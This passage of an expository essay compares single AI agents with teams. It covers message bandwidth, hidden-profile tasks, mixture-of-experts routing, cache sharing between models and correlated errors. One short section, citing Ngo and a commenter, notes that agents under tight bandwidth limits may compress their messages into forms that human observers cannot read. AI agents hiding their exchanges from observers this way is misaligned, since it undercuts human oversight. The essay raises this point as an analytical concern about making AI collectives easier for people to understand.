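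The vectors also have a tighter limit, which is that together they can't hold more information than the text in the model's context, since the model computes them from it. For the ledger agent, that text is 5,000 tokens, or at most 85,000 bits. Another copy of the same model could rebuild every vector by reading the full text. Text is therefore an adequate channel between copies if the sender passes on all of it, although the receiver has to process it again.

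The table shows how long 85,000 bits would take over three kinds of link.

| Link | Bits per second | Time for 85,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech | about 39 | 36 minutes |
| A language model writing 100 tokens a second | at most 1,700 | 50 seconds |
| Nvidia's NVLink between chips (2024 version), one direction | about 7 trillion | 12 nanoseconds |

The figure for speech comes from a 2019 study of 17 languages by Coupé and colleagues. It estimates the information speakers convey, while the other two rates are upper limits, so the three are only roughly comparable. Still, writing is clearly the slow part of a handoff between agents. An agent that forwards its existing text instead of writing a summary could deliver it almost instantly.

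### Choosing what to send

Many tasks need agents to exchange very few bits, provided they are the right ones. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a customer who orders one of two equally common connectors. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If each sends the type it knows, which takes one bit, they can tell whether the right connector arrived. If each instead sends its estimate of the chance that the types match, both always send 50%, so neither learns whether they do.

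Chu and Shen tested this with teams of small Qwen models. The team judged 44 of 60 orders correctly when the agents pooled their probability estimates, and all 60 when they passed on the product specifications. The estimates were accurate, so the loss came entirely from the format of the messages.

Asking a question first can save a lot of bandwidth. Suppose one agent has a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each of 1,024 error codes, and another needs the entry for one code. If the first agent doesn't know which code, it has to send about 1,024 bits to be sure of including the right entry. If the second agent sends the code first, the question takes 10 bits and the answer takes one. Asking adds an extra exchange, however, so sending the whole manual may be faster over a high-latency link.

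With a limit of 64 tokens and manuals of 16 or 64 entries, agents that asked first were right in all 100 cases, compared with 74 for agents that sent as many entries as would fit. The advantage disappeared when Chu and Shen packed the entries into a compact code, because the whole manual then fitted into the message. With 1,024 entries, the coded manual fitted into 256 tokens, but the receiving agent answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 once it could reason for longer, so the message had contained everything and the agent had simply had trouble reading it.

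The chemistry system was like an agent that receives an estimate instead of a fact. A bare rejection carries at most one bit. If the bank's limit is at most $100 million and is given to the nearest thousand, it has about 100,000 possible values and would fit into 17 bits, the capacity of a single token. Greater bandwidth would not have helped, because the finance system had not identified the limit as worth sending.

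### The argument for an ideal single agent

A single agent doesn't have to choose what to send, and information theory makes this advantage precise. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ a message composed from $C$. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that

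$$I(Y;M) \leq I(Y;C)$$

Writing a message can lose information about the answer but can't add any. In the connector example, the two connector types together give one bit of information about whether they match, and the two estimates of 50% give none.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses this theorem to argue for single agents. Whenever the last member of a team answers from $M$, a single agent with $C$ could write the same message to itself and answer exactly as that member would, so it would be right equally often. An ideal single agent that sees everything therefore can't do worse than an ideal agent that sees a summary. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) proves the same for any network of agents in which the last one sees only what the others pass on.

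The theorem doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. A large number determines its prime factors, so a message that lists them adds no information, but it could save the reader years of computation. The argument also assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. According to *PACE* (2026), the argument holds in practice only if both systems have the same total number of reasoning tokens and the single agent doesn't get worse as its context grows. A narrow system has a more basic limitation, because it can't use information unrelated to its task. A loan calculator, for example, couldn't use chemistry records even if it had all of them.

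### When a summary beats the full record

Real models do get worse as their contexts grow. In the ledger task, a single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context and 71% wrong with more than 36,000. The kind of text also mattered. When Anchan and Sen added up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose to separate arithmetic problems, the same model made about as many arithmetic mistakes as it did without the prose, but it left out the required answer line in a quarter of its replies.

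Handoffs pay off once the errors they prevent outweigh the information they lose. If losses grow in proportion to the length of the context, and a new agent takes over after every step, this happens when the number of steps exceeds

$$\frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

Here $h$ is the loss per handoff, $s$ is the length of the note, $k$ is the number of tokens each step adds, and $\lambda$ is the extra loss per token of context. With $h = 0.02$, $s = 300$, $k = 400$ and $\lambda = 0.000005$, handoffs are worthwhile from the 22nd step onward. If a better model halves $\lambda$, they are worthwhile only from the 42nd.

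From their measurements, Anchan and Sen predicted that a chain of agents with five transactions each would overtake a single agent at about ten transactions. They tested only longer ledgers, and there the chain was ahead each time:

| Transactions | Single agent, final balance right | Chain of agents, final balance right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The model was small and had little room to reason, so stronger models would probably reach the crossover much later. The result is also weak evidence for using several agents, because a single agent that wrote itself a note every five transactions and cleared its context would do the same work in the same way. Anchan and Sen describe the second agent in such cases as incidental.

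### Single agents and teams with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela of Stanford University compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave the single agent and each team the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over two sets of questions and four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, agents work through them in order, and a last agent combines the results. In the debate team, two agents answer the question and criticise each other's answers.

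| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 36% | 37% |
| 500 | 39% | 38% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 38% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 42% | 39% | 40% |
| 5,000 | 43% | 39% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% | 42% |

On average, the teams beat single agents only with a budget of 100 tokens, too few for either to reason usefully. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, however, the debate team beat the standard single agent at every budget, for instance by 47% to 42% with 5,000 tokens. But the budget is a guide for Gemini rather than a strict limit, and the team produced several times as much visible reasoning. A single agent told to consider several interpretations of the question reached 45.5%, closing most of the gap.

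Teams also won when Tran and Kiela heavily damaged the reasoning before the model wrote its answer. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, a single Qwen3 agent led the sequential team by 24% to 22%. With 70% replaced, the team led by 22.5% to 20%, and it also led slightly when 70% of the words were masked. Irrelevant sentences did less harm, and the single agent stayed ahead even with thirty of them. This fits the theory, which gives no guarantee to an agent that can't use its context properly, but random tokens only crudely imitate the way contexts deteriorate in real work.

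It is hard to tell how much of the teams' disadvantage comes from handoffs. A 2025 taxonomy of team failures by Cemri and colleagues, based on older models, includes cases in which orchestration makes a team drift from its task or lose information. Tran and Kiela's error counts give a rough idea of how often such losses decide the outcome. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team didn't. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning and then got lost. In the other 101 it never appeared, although an early mistake passed on in a message could explain some of those. The single agent also found and then dropped the right answer in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team answered correctly.

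Without a limit on thinking, the gap almost vanished for newer models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a sequential team. But every member of these teams saw the original question and had the same general knowledge, so messages only had to carry intermediate results.

### Facts that only one member has

Messages matter more when each member starts with different facts. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this in 1985 with an experimental design now known as the hidden profile. All members of a group know some facts that favour a wrong option, and each also knows facts that no one else has, which together favour the right one. The group can find the right answer only if its members mention these. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups talked much more about the facts they all knew and were significantly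 less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town and that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Only North Hill is safe, but no agent can tell from its own facts alone.

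Human groups and teams of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had similar trouble with three of these tasks:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, teams were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Of the generated tasks, Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts, which raises the single-agent figure but doesn't explain why discussion helped so little. The four private facts in the evacuation task can be summarized in fewer than thirty words, so the agents had ample room to mention them. Agents could use a fact once someone had mentioned it, but they didn't consider that other agents might not know what they knew, or might have facts they hadn't yet shared.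 Larger groups did worse, while a structured procedure for exchanging information helped substantially.

In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks and gave a separate decision-maker different records of what the agents knew. A small Qwen model was right 91% of the time with only the private facts and 6% with only the shared ones. It and other models did worse with the complete transcript of a free discussion than with no record at all. The agents had plenty of bandwidth, but they had filled the transcript with the shared facts.

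In 480 further tasks, Imel and colleagues varied who knew the helpful and the misleading facts. Averaged over all the arrangements, summaries that kept the rarest facts did no better than summaries that kept facts at random. Keeping the relevant facts worked better on average but failed in the classic arrangement, because misleading facts are relevant too. In one task, a supplier had a perfect record in electrical safety checks but took nine days to respond to urgent repair requests. A summary that keeps only one of these facts is true and relevant, but it can still reverse the decision.

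The decision-makers also gave extra weight to facts labelled with many agents' names. Removing or shuffling the names raised accuracy in the classic arrangement by 13 to 24 points. A single agent with all the facts would see each one once, so it would avoid this error and would not have to decide what to mention.

### When many agents beat one stronger agent

Members who don't know what to leave out could send everything, but in a large team nobody could read it all. Liu, Kong and Pei published a theory in January 2026 that includes this limit and predicts when many agents achieve more than one agent that thinks for longer on the same fixed budget, which they call budgeted synergy.

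All the agents in the theory vote on the same yes-or-no question. An agent's edge $\mu$ is its advantage over a coin toss, defined so that its accuracy is $(1+\mu)/2$. An accuracy of 60% is an edge of 0.2. Three quantities decide the outcome:

- $\beta$ is the return on extra computation for a single agent. With $\beta = 0.2$, ten times the computation multiplies a small edge by $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6.
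- $\gamma$ is the share of the edge that survives a message. It rises with the length of the message.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' failures. At 0 they fail independently, and as it approaches 1 they make the same mistakes, so voting gains nothing.

The context window limits how many votes one agent can collect. With a window of 100,000 tokens and messages of 1,000, it can read at most 100 messages. Longer messages preserve more of each agent's edge but leave room for fewer agents. A larger team needs a hierarchy, in which groups of $b$ agents vote and pass each result up to the next level. Each level multiplies a small edge by

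$$\alpha = \gamma\,[\rho + (1-\rho)\,g_b]$$

where $g_b$ is the gain from $b$ independent votes, which is 1.5 for three agents and 1.875 for five. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, every level weakens the signal, and a tall hierarchy ends up no better than a coin toss. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the edge grows until it levels off, short of perfect accuracy if messages lose anything.

To beat a single agent with the same budget, the hierarchy has to pass a higher threshold:

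$$\alpha > b^{\beta}$$

For groups of five with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.2$, $\alpha$ is 1.53. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the threshold is 1.38 and the team wins once its budget is large enough to cover the messages. If $\beta$ is 0.3, the threshold is 1.62 and the single agent wins. Shorter messages can also reverse the result. With $\gamma$ at 0.7, $\alpha$ falls to 1.19 and the single agent wins at both values of $\beta$.

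A chain that only relays a result does worse than a hierarchy. Each message multiplies the result's edge over chance by $\gamma$, so after $L$ messages only $\gamma^L$ of that edge remains. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a yes-or-no answer that starts out 90% reliable is 64% reliable after ten handoffs. The ledger agents avoided this loss because each received new transactions and passed on nearly exact figures.

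Liu, Kong and Pei checked the thresholds only in simulations that share the theory's assumptions. More importantly for a collection of narrow systems, the theory describes many attempts at one question rather than a division of labour. A chemistry system and a loan calculator would probably make different mistakes, which keeps $\rho$ low, but they can't vote on each other's questions. The theory does explain why a hierarchy can be worthwhile, which is that context windows are limited and agents use them imperfectly. Without those limits, one agent that read every message in full would always do at least as well as a hierarchy.

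### Advantages of a narrow channel

A limit on messages can improve them. The ledger notes left out thousands of tokens of padding, and the agents that received them made fewer mistakes. Ngo suggested in *AGIs as collectives* that people might find a collective easier to understand than a single AGI. The members of a collective have to pass information to each other in some standard language, while the modules of a single AGI may develop specialised ways to communicate. Ngo thought that restricting the bandwidth between members might also help people understand a collective.

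A commenter on the essay argued that limiting how much two AIs can send each other could make their messages either easier or harder for an observer to interpret. If the AIs have one very important bit to exchange and gigabytes of slightly useful data, an observer can tell which bit matters when they are limited to sending one. But a tight limit also gives the AIs a reason to compress their messages, and well-compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress it.

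Packing more information into each token tends to make a message harder for people to read. English is readable partly because it is predictable, and predictable tokens carry few bits. A message that carried the full 17 bits per token would use all 100,000 tokens equally often and look like gibberish. The compact code that Chu and Shen designed has a milder version of this problem. It fits 64 yes-or-no entries into 16 characters, which nobody can interpret without knowing the order of the entries.

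Designers who want readable exchanges should therefore control the language of the messages more than their length. They could require plain English and allow messages long enough for it, though this would use more tokens and take longer. They would also have to rule out the direct exchange of internal states, which would carry far more information per step but be unreadable to people without special tools.

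## Shared representations and joint training

One model's internal states may be as unreadable to another model as they are to people. If so, a wider or faster link between them would not help. Suppose the chemistry network stores the state of the reactor as (80, 200), for 80 bar and 200 °C, while the engineering network lists temperature first. If the engineering network took in this pair directly, it would design walls for 200 bar at 80 °C.

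Real networks differ in far more than two numbers, because nothing in training determines which number stands for what. Swapping two units in a layer doesn't change a network's behaviour as long as their connections move with them. A layer of 4,096 units can therefore hold the same information in an enormous number of orders, and two networks that start training from different random numbers will almost certainly end up with different orders. Two networks that communicate in text avoid this problem because they learned the same words.

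Two systems that both use English share a vocabulary, so each can read the other's messages, but each has to build its own internal state from the words. Two copies of one model also share weights, the parameters that determine how a network transforms its input, so a given vector represents the same thing in both. Joint training adjusts several parts at once to improve a common result, so that each part learns to produce output the others can use.

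Shared representations and joint training can exist separately. The layers of a network train jointly but have different weights, while copies of a model have the same weights but usually haven't been trained to work together. The GPT-4.1 agents in the evacuation task, for example, could understand each other but still failed to mention the facts that mattered.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

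Many single models contain specialised parts that trained jointly. Most leading language models use a design called a mixture of experts, according to the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. A language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through dozens of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector, so later layers can use what earlier ones contributed. In a mixture-of-experts layer, small networks called experts divide up part of this work. For each token:

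1. A router gives every expert a score, based on the token's vector $x$.
2. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights $g_i$ that add up to 1.
3. Each selected expert $E_i$ computes a new vector of the same length from $x$.
4. The layer adds the weighted sum of these vectors to the original one.

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{selected}} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

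Suppose $k$ is 2 and the two highest scores are 2 and 1. Softmax converts these scores to weights of $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 0.73$ and 0.27. If the two experts return (1, 0) and (0, 2), the weighted sum is (0.73, 0.54). Adding this to an existing vector of (3, 1) gives (3.73, 1.54). The next layer receives only this total, without each expert's separate contribution.

Mixture-of-experts models date from the early 1990s, but Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) made them practical at very large scale in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. They built networks with thousands of experts and up to 137 billion parameters. The router tended to send everything to a few experts, which then improved faster and were chosen even more often, so the team added a penalty for uneven use. The experts specialised by syntax and meaning rather than by professional field. One handled the word "a" where it introduced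 the object of a phrase about importance or leadership, as in "plays a central role".

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters. It has 60 mixture-of-experts layers with 384 experts each. In each layer, a router picks eight experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token, so only about 3% of the parameters are active for any one token. For a 300-token answer, the routers make 144,000 selections, and each selected expert receives and returns a vector of 7,168 numbers. An orchestrator directing a team of narrow systems might hand out work five times in the same job.

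Such a model meets half the definition of a collection, because it combines the outputs of many parts to do what none of them does alone, but the parts are not separate systems. Outside its layer, an expert can't take in a question or give an answer, because it only turns one unlabelled vector into another. The model is also one AI by the cable-cutting test. Operators often spread the experts over many chips, so physical distance alone doesn't make them separate. The model is one system because training adjusted the router, the experts and the rest of the model together, towards one objective, until each part depended on the exact encoding the others used.

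### Do parts that learned together work better?

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo argued that an optimiser designs the modules of a single AGI to fit each other, so they probably work together more efficiently than the members of a collective. In his view, this explains why doubling the size of one person's brain would add far more intelligence than pairing that person with a colleague. But a single AGI is more rigid than a collective. People can improve their rules for working together far more easily than their brains, and a collective AGI could likewise redesign its own structure.

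The brain example is plausible but doesn't isolate the effect of joint optimisation. The two halves of a double-sized brain would have developed together, but they would also have a far wider and faster link than two people who talk. If the large brain performed better, bandwidth might fully explain the difference. A fair test would keep the link the same and change only whether the parts are trained together.

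In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained copies of one language model separately on mathematics, program code and Wikipedia, then merged them into one network, with parts of each copy as its experts. After a final stage of joint training, this network did at least as well as one whose experts had trained together throughout with the same amount of computation. Early joint training therefore seems to matter less than Ngo's argument suggests. But the copies started from the same model, so their encodings were still similar when they were merged.

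Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, trained only the links between already trained models, about 13 million parameters. A planner, a critic and a solver from three different model families worked in a loop. The links were small networks that converted each model's internal vectors into input for the next. Only the solver wrote text, at the end of the third round. The table compares this system with a team that exchanged text in the same loop and with a single agent fine-tuned on the same data.

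| Test | Fine-tuned single agent | Team with text | Team with trained links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 83% | 86% | 88% |
| Competition mathematics, 2025 | 73% | 73% | 87% |
| Competition mathematics, 2026 | 77% | 73% | 87% |
| Graduate-level science | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Programming | 39% | 39% | 43% |
| Medicine | 77% | 77% | 79% |

The two competitions have only 30 problems each, so a 13-point lead means four more problems solved. On the other four tests, the trained links scored about three points higher than text on average. The experiment supports Ngo, but it changed both the medium and the training, so it can't show how much each contributed.

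A second arrangement linked three language models, specialised in code, science and mathematics, to a fourth that combined their results. It beat the best specialist on each test by an average of 6.2%. These specialists aren't narrow in the strict sense, but they are narrower than the agents in most team experiments. The result suggests that a tight link can help dissimilar parts too.

A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that a single AGI would have to be hard to reorganise, since many of the things that make brains hard to modify don't apply to software. Engineers can copy, retrain and edit a network, but they can't simply replace one expert in Kimi K2.5 with an expert from another model, because the new one would use a different encoding. A team that exchanges text can replace its chemistry agent in minutes. If the plant needs a plan for protected bats, the text-based team can add a member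 that same day, while a jointly trained system needs data and more training before a new part works with the rest.

### Exchanging internal states

Separately running models can also exchange internal states, usually through the key-value cache. In this cache, a language model stores vectors called keys and values at each layer for every token it has read. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and takes information from the matching values. A model that received another's cache could continue as if it had read the same text, provided both models encoded keys and values in the same way.

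Copies of one model meet this condition automatically. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver all ran on the same model, and the method required no additional training. Each agent reasoned without writing words by feeding its last internal vector back in as its next input, usually for 40 to 80 steps. A fixed calculation first converted each vector to the form of a normal input. The agent then passed its whole cache to the next agent, and only the solver wrote an answer.

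These teams were about four times as fast as teams that exchanged text and used about 70% fewer tokens. Their accuracy was only about 1.5 percentage points higher, averaged over 24 comparisons. This small gain fits the point that a copy can rebuild the sender's vectors from the full text, so sending the vectors directly mostly saves the time needed to write and reread that text.

According to *Beyond tokens*, copies of a model need no alignment to share representations, versions fine-tuned from the same model have similar but not identical encodings, and models with different architectures need a learned mapping. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) found that the raw caches of two models from the same family, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, were far apart. They trained a network called a fuser to combine caches despite such differences. Both models read the same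 question, and at each layer the fuser combines their caches and adds the result to the receiving model's cache. A gate at each layer can switch this off where it doesn't help.

The addition was essential. Average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 21% when the translated cache replaced the receiver's own, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. With the complete method, it was 48%. The next table shows where the improvement came from when a 0.6-billion-parameter model received states from a different 0.5-billion-parameter model.

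| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37% |
| Receiver after fine-tuning, alone | 42% |
| Receiver with text from the other model | 43% |
| Two copies of the receiver, joined by a fuser | 46% |
| Receiver and the other model, joined by a fuser | 48% |

Fu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the other model's different understanding of the question. That part looks small, because a fuser between two copies of the same model already provides more than nine of the 11 points gained over the receiver alone. The speed gain is clearer. On one test, an exchange through text took 1.6 seconds, most of it spent writing 80 tokens. The fuser took 0.09 seconds, and the whole process using it took less than half a second.

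The method also worked when the sender was a Llama or Gemma model and the receiver was a Qwen model. But both models had received the question, so the cache only had to supplement what the receiver already had. In the plant, the finance system would be sending information about a bank letter that the chemistry system hasn't received.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *See What I See, Know What I Think*. They first had a model with 4 billion parameters pass its cache to a copy of itself. When the copy could see the question, it solved 88% of a set of school mathematics problems using only 10 of the cache's 288 groups of vectors, compared with 92% using all of them. When it couldn't see the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups, so it needed most of the cache.

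When the models differed, an adapter translated the sender's cache for the receiver. It was trained first to convert the sender's cache into the one the receiver would have built from the same text, and then to help the receiver answer correctly. In one test, a model with 8 billion parameters read the questions, and a model with 4 billion had to answer from the translated cache alone. The smaller model answered 82% of a set of harder mathematics problems correctly, compared with 63% when the two models exchanged text instead, even though it could also see the questions in the text exchange.

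Much of this advantage depended on the kind of task, so direct exchange between different models works less generally than text does. The adapter had trained on similar mathematics and science questions. On a broad test of general knowledge, when both models saw the question, text did better than direct exchange for all six model pairs. A Mistral model could pass useful states to a Qwen model, but when only the Mistral model saw the question, direct exchange beat text only on the kinds of task used in training.

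*Think Before You Speak* (2026) blended the caches of two models of different sizes without a trained adapter. This requires caches with the same dimensions, and the tested pairs came from one family and split text into the same tokens. Otherwise, designers need a new adapter for every pair. If each direction needs its own, ten models that all exchange states need 90 adapters, whereas models that communicate in English need none.

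Caches are also large. The 4-billion-parameter model stores about 1.2 million bits for each token, while the token itself carries at most 17. The cache for a 5,000-token context is therefore about 6 billion bits. Sending it would take under a millisecond over the NVLink connection between two chips, but about six seconds over a gigabit internet connection. Tightly linked agents would therefore work best in the same cluster, much like the layers of a single model.

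### Do separately trained models become alike?

Designers would need less translation between models if the models encoded the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their internal encodings converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

Part of the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis came from faulty measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the encodings are unrelated. Longer vectors produce more accidental similarity, and researchers who search more layers for the best match find a better one by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that a picture of a dog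 in one network might be paired with a sentence about bridges in the other, and measured how much similarity remained.

After the correction, the trend towards a common overall structure largely disappeared, but the overlap in which inputs the networks place near each other remained. Researchers measure this overlap by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and counting how many are the same. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours. Real networks share significantly more than chance predicts, so they tend to place the same things near each other, though not at the same distances.

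Other work finds more shared structure. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that vision and language models have approximately matching directions, after a rotation, for making each word or image class a more likely output, though their activity as a whole doesn't match this way. A rotation fitted on some words also worked for others. That would make translation fairly simple but still necessary, because a network that receives unrotated vectors would mix up the pressure and the temperature.

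*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared 44 vision and language models and separated their representations into a common component that represents meaning and a private one that reflects each model's abilities. Only the common component lined up under a simple transformation. If this holds generally, information about what a model has seen may be easier to transfer to another model than skill at using that information.

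The causes are also in dispute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were more similar before training (a score of 0.86) than after it (0.61), so much of the resemblance must come from their common architecture. Gröger and colleagues' work gives reason to distrust such raw scores. The results in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) are also consistent with convergence depending on architecture and, for most of the models tested, on similar training data, but the paper leaves the question open. If convergence does depend on these, the encodings of a yield predictor and a loan calculator are unlikely to match, because the two differ in both architecture and training data.

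### What copies can't do for each other

Copies of a model interpret each other's outputs best, but they make the same mistakes. If a model lacks information about a chemical reaction, a second copy that checks its work will usually miss the resulting errors too. Singer and Garzino Demo make the same objection to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Because these experts train together on one objective, they share assumptions and blind spots, so their outputs aren't independent in the way a team's views are.

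The best-known argument for variety is a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. The agents look for the best solution to a problem by taking turns. Each starts from the best solution so far, improves it if it can, and passes it on until nobody can improve it further. The theorem assumes that:

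- all agents agree on which of two solutions is better, and none ever makes a solution worse
- no agent reaches the best solution from every starting point
- for every solution except the best, at least one agent in the pool can improve it
- one agent in the pool has a higher average result than any other

If we draw enough agents at random from such a pool, then for some group size, a random group will almost certainly outperform a same-sized group of the individually best agents.

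A small example shows why. Four designs are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. The better agent reaches the fourth design from anywhere except the third, where it gets stuck, so its average result over the four starting points is 3.75. The weaker agent can improve only the third design, which it turns into the fourth, so it averages 2.75. Two copies of the better agent get stuck in the same place and still average 3.75. A pair with one agent of each kind always reaches the fourth design and averages 4.

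In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem is trivial. If we draw from the pool of agents often enough, the best agents drawn are all copies of the single best one, which must sometimes fail. A large enough random group contains every kind of agent, and the theorem assumes that such a group always finds the best solution. Thompson concluded that the theorem supports no general claim about diversity in human groups. In 2019, Singer replied to a related criticism, defending the view that diversity, and not mere randomness, explains why random groups succeed in Hong and Page's simulations.

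Thompson's objection is convincing for people, because nobody can hire ten copies of the best engineer, but less so for AI, where ten copies of the best model are the standard team. But the theorem assumes that no agent always succeeds, so it excludes the most relevant competitor, a single general system. In the small case, such a system would reach the fourth design every time without a partner if it knew both methods.

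In their 2026 case for diverse AI teams, Singer and Garzino Demo argue that no single model will know all the useful methods. Many approaches to hard problems look promising but fail, and one model may avoid a failed approach that another gets stuck on. They add that a varied group keeps pursuing unpopular ideas. For decades, most researchers blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers, while a few pursued the bacterial explanation that proved correct. A group can also let some members take risks while others check carefully.

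They suggest three ways to create variety: making a model's word choice more random, giving it different instructions, and using models with different training data or architectures. The last should matter most because the first two leave the underlying gaps in place. They expect AI teams to avoid most of the friction that disagreement causes among people, often with negligible extra computation. The experiments on handoffs and shared budgets suggest that this estimate of the computation needed is optimistic.

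### How often different models make the same mistake

The case for diverse teams depends on whether available models fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random selection among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, tested on questions with up to ten options, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random selection.

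Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, gave matching wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. A team of leading models therefore has less variety to exploit. Some answers may match only because a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, but this still reduces the variety within the team.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured that effect. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98% of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found similar room for improvement in graduate-level science, where at least one of 52 models was right on every one of 130 questions. On a set of mathematics problems, 17 models all failed on the same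 5% or so, which limits what any combination of them could achieve.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. For 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found an average correlation between errors of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, using one method of reading the models' internal states. If two models accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept the same false statement at a rate of

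$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each err on 20% of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would err on the same 4% of statements. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, the figure is 9.8%, and with 0.26 it is 8.2%. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but each model's error rate fell to 15%, the figure would be 6.8%. A designer may therefore gain more from a more accurate second model than from one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

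The Colombian result also suggests that Hong and Page's assumption that every agent can recognise a better solution when it sees one fails in practice. At least one of the 15 models nearly always had the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify it. Variety should help much more where answers can be checked independently of the models' opinions, such as by running a program's tests or using a proof checker.

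## What human organisations show

Firms have combined the work of many people for centuries, so they offer far more evidence about coordination than teams of AI models do. But people are general agents even when their jobs are narrow. A chemist in a design firm knows what a bank is and can see that a question about protected bats needs someone else. Firms are therefore better evidence about teams of general agents than about collections of narrow systems that know nothing beyond their own tasks.

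### Why one firm doesn't employ everyone

Economists usually describe an economy as coordinated by prices. If welders earn more in shipbuilding than in construction, some of them change industry without any order from above. But within a firm, as the economist Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), a worker moves to another department because a manager orders it. Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has its own costs. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer needs only one contract, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

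An open-ended employment contract is most valuable when the employer doesn't yet know what it will need. A company that buys a yield prediction from a supplier has to specify it in advance, but it can tell a chemist it employs to drop the prediction and look into a corrosion problem.

Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production, and gave three possible reasons. As a firm grows, each additional transaction may be harder to organise. Its managers may make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. It may also have to pay more for some of them, because small firms offer other advantages, such as independence. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction costs as much as carrying it out on the market or in another firm. Coase expected organising costs and mistakes to rise when transactions cover a wide area, differ a lot or involve prices likely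 to change.

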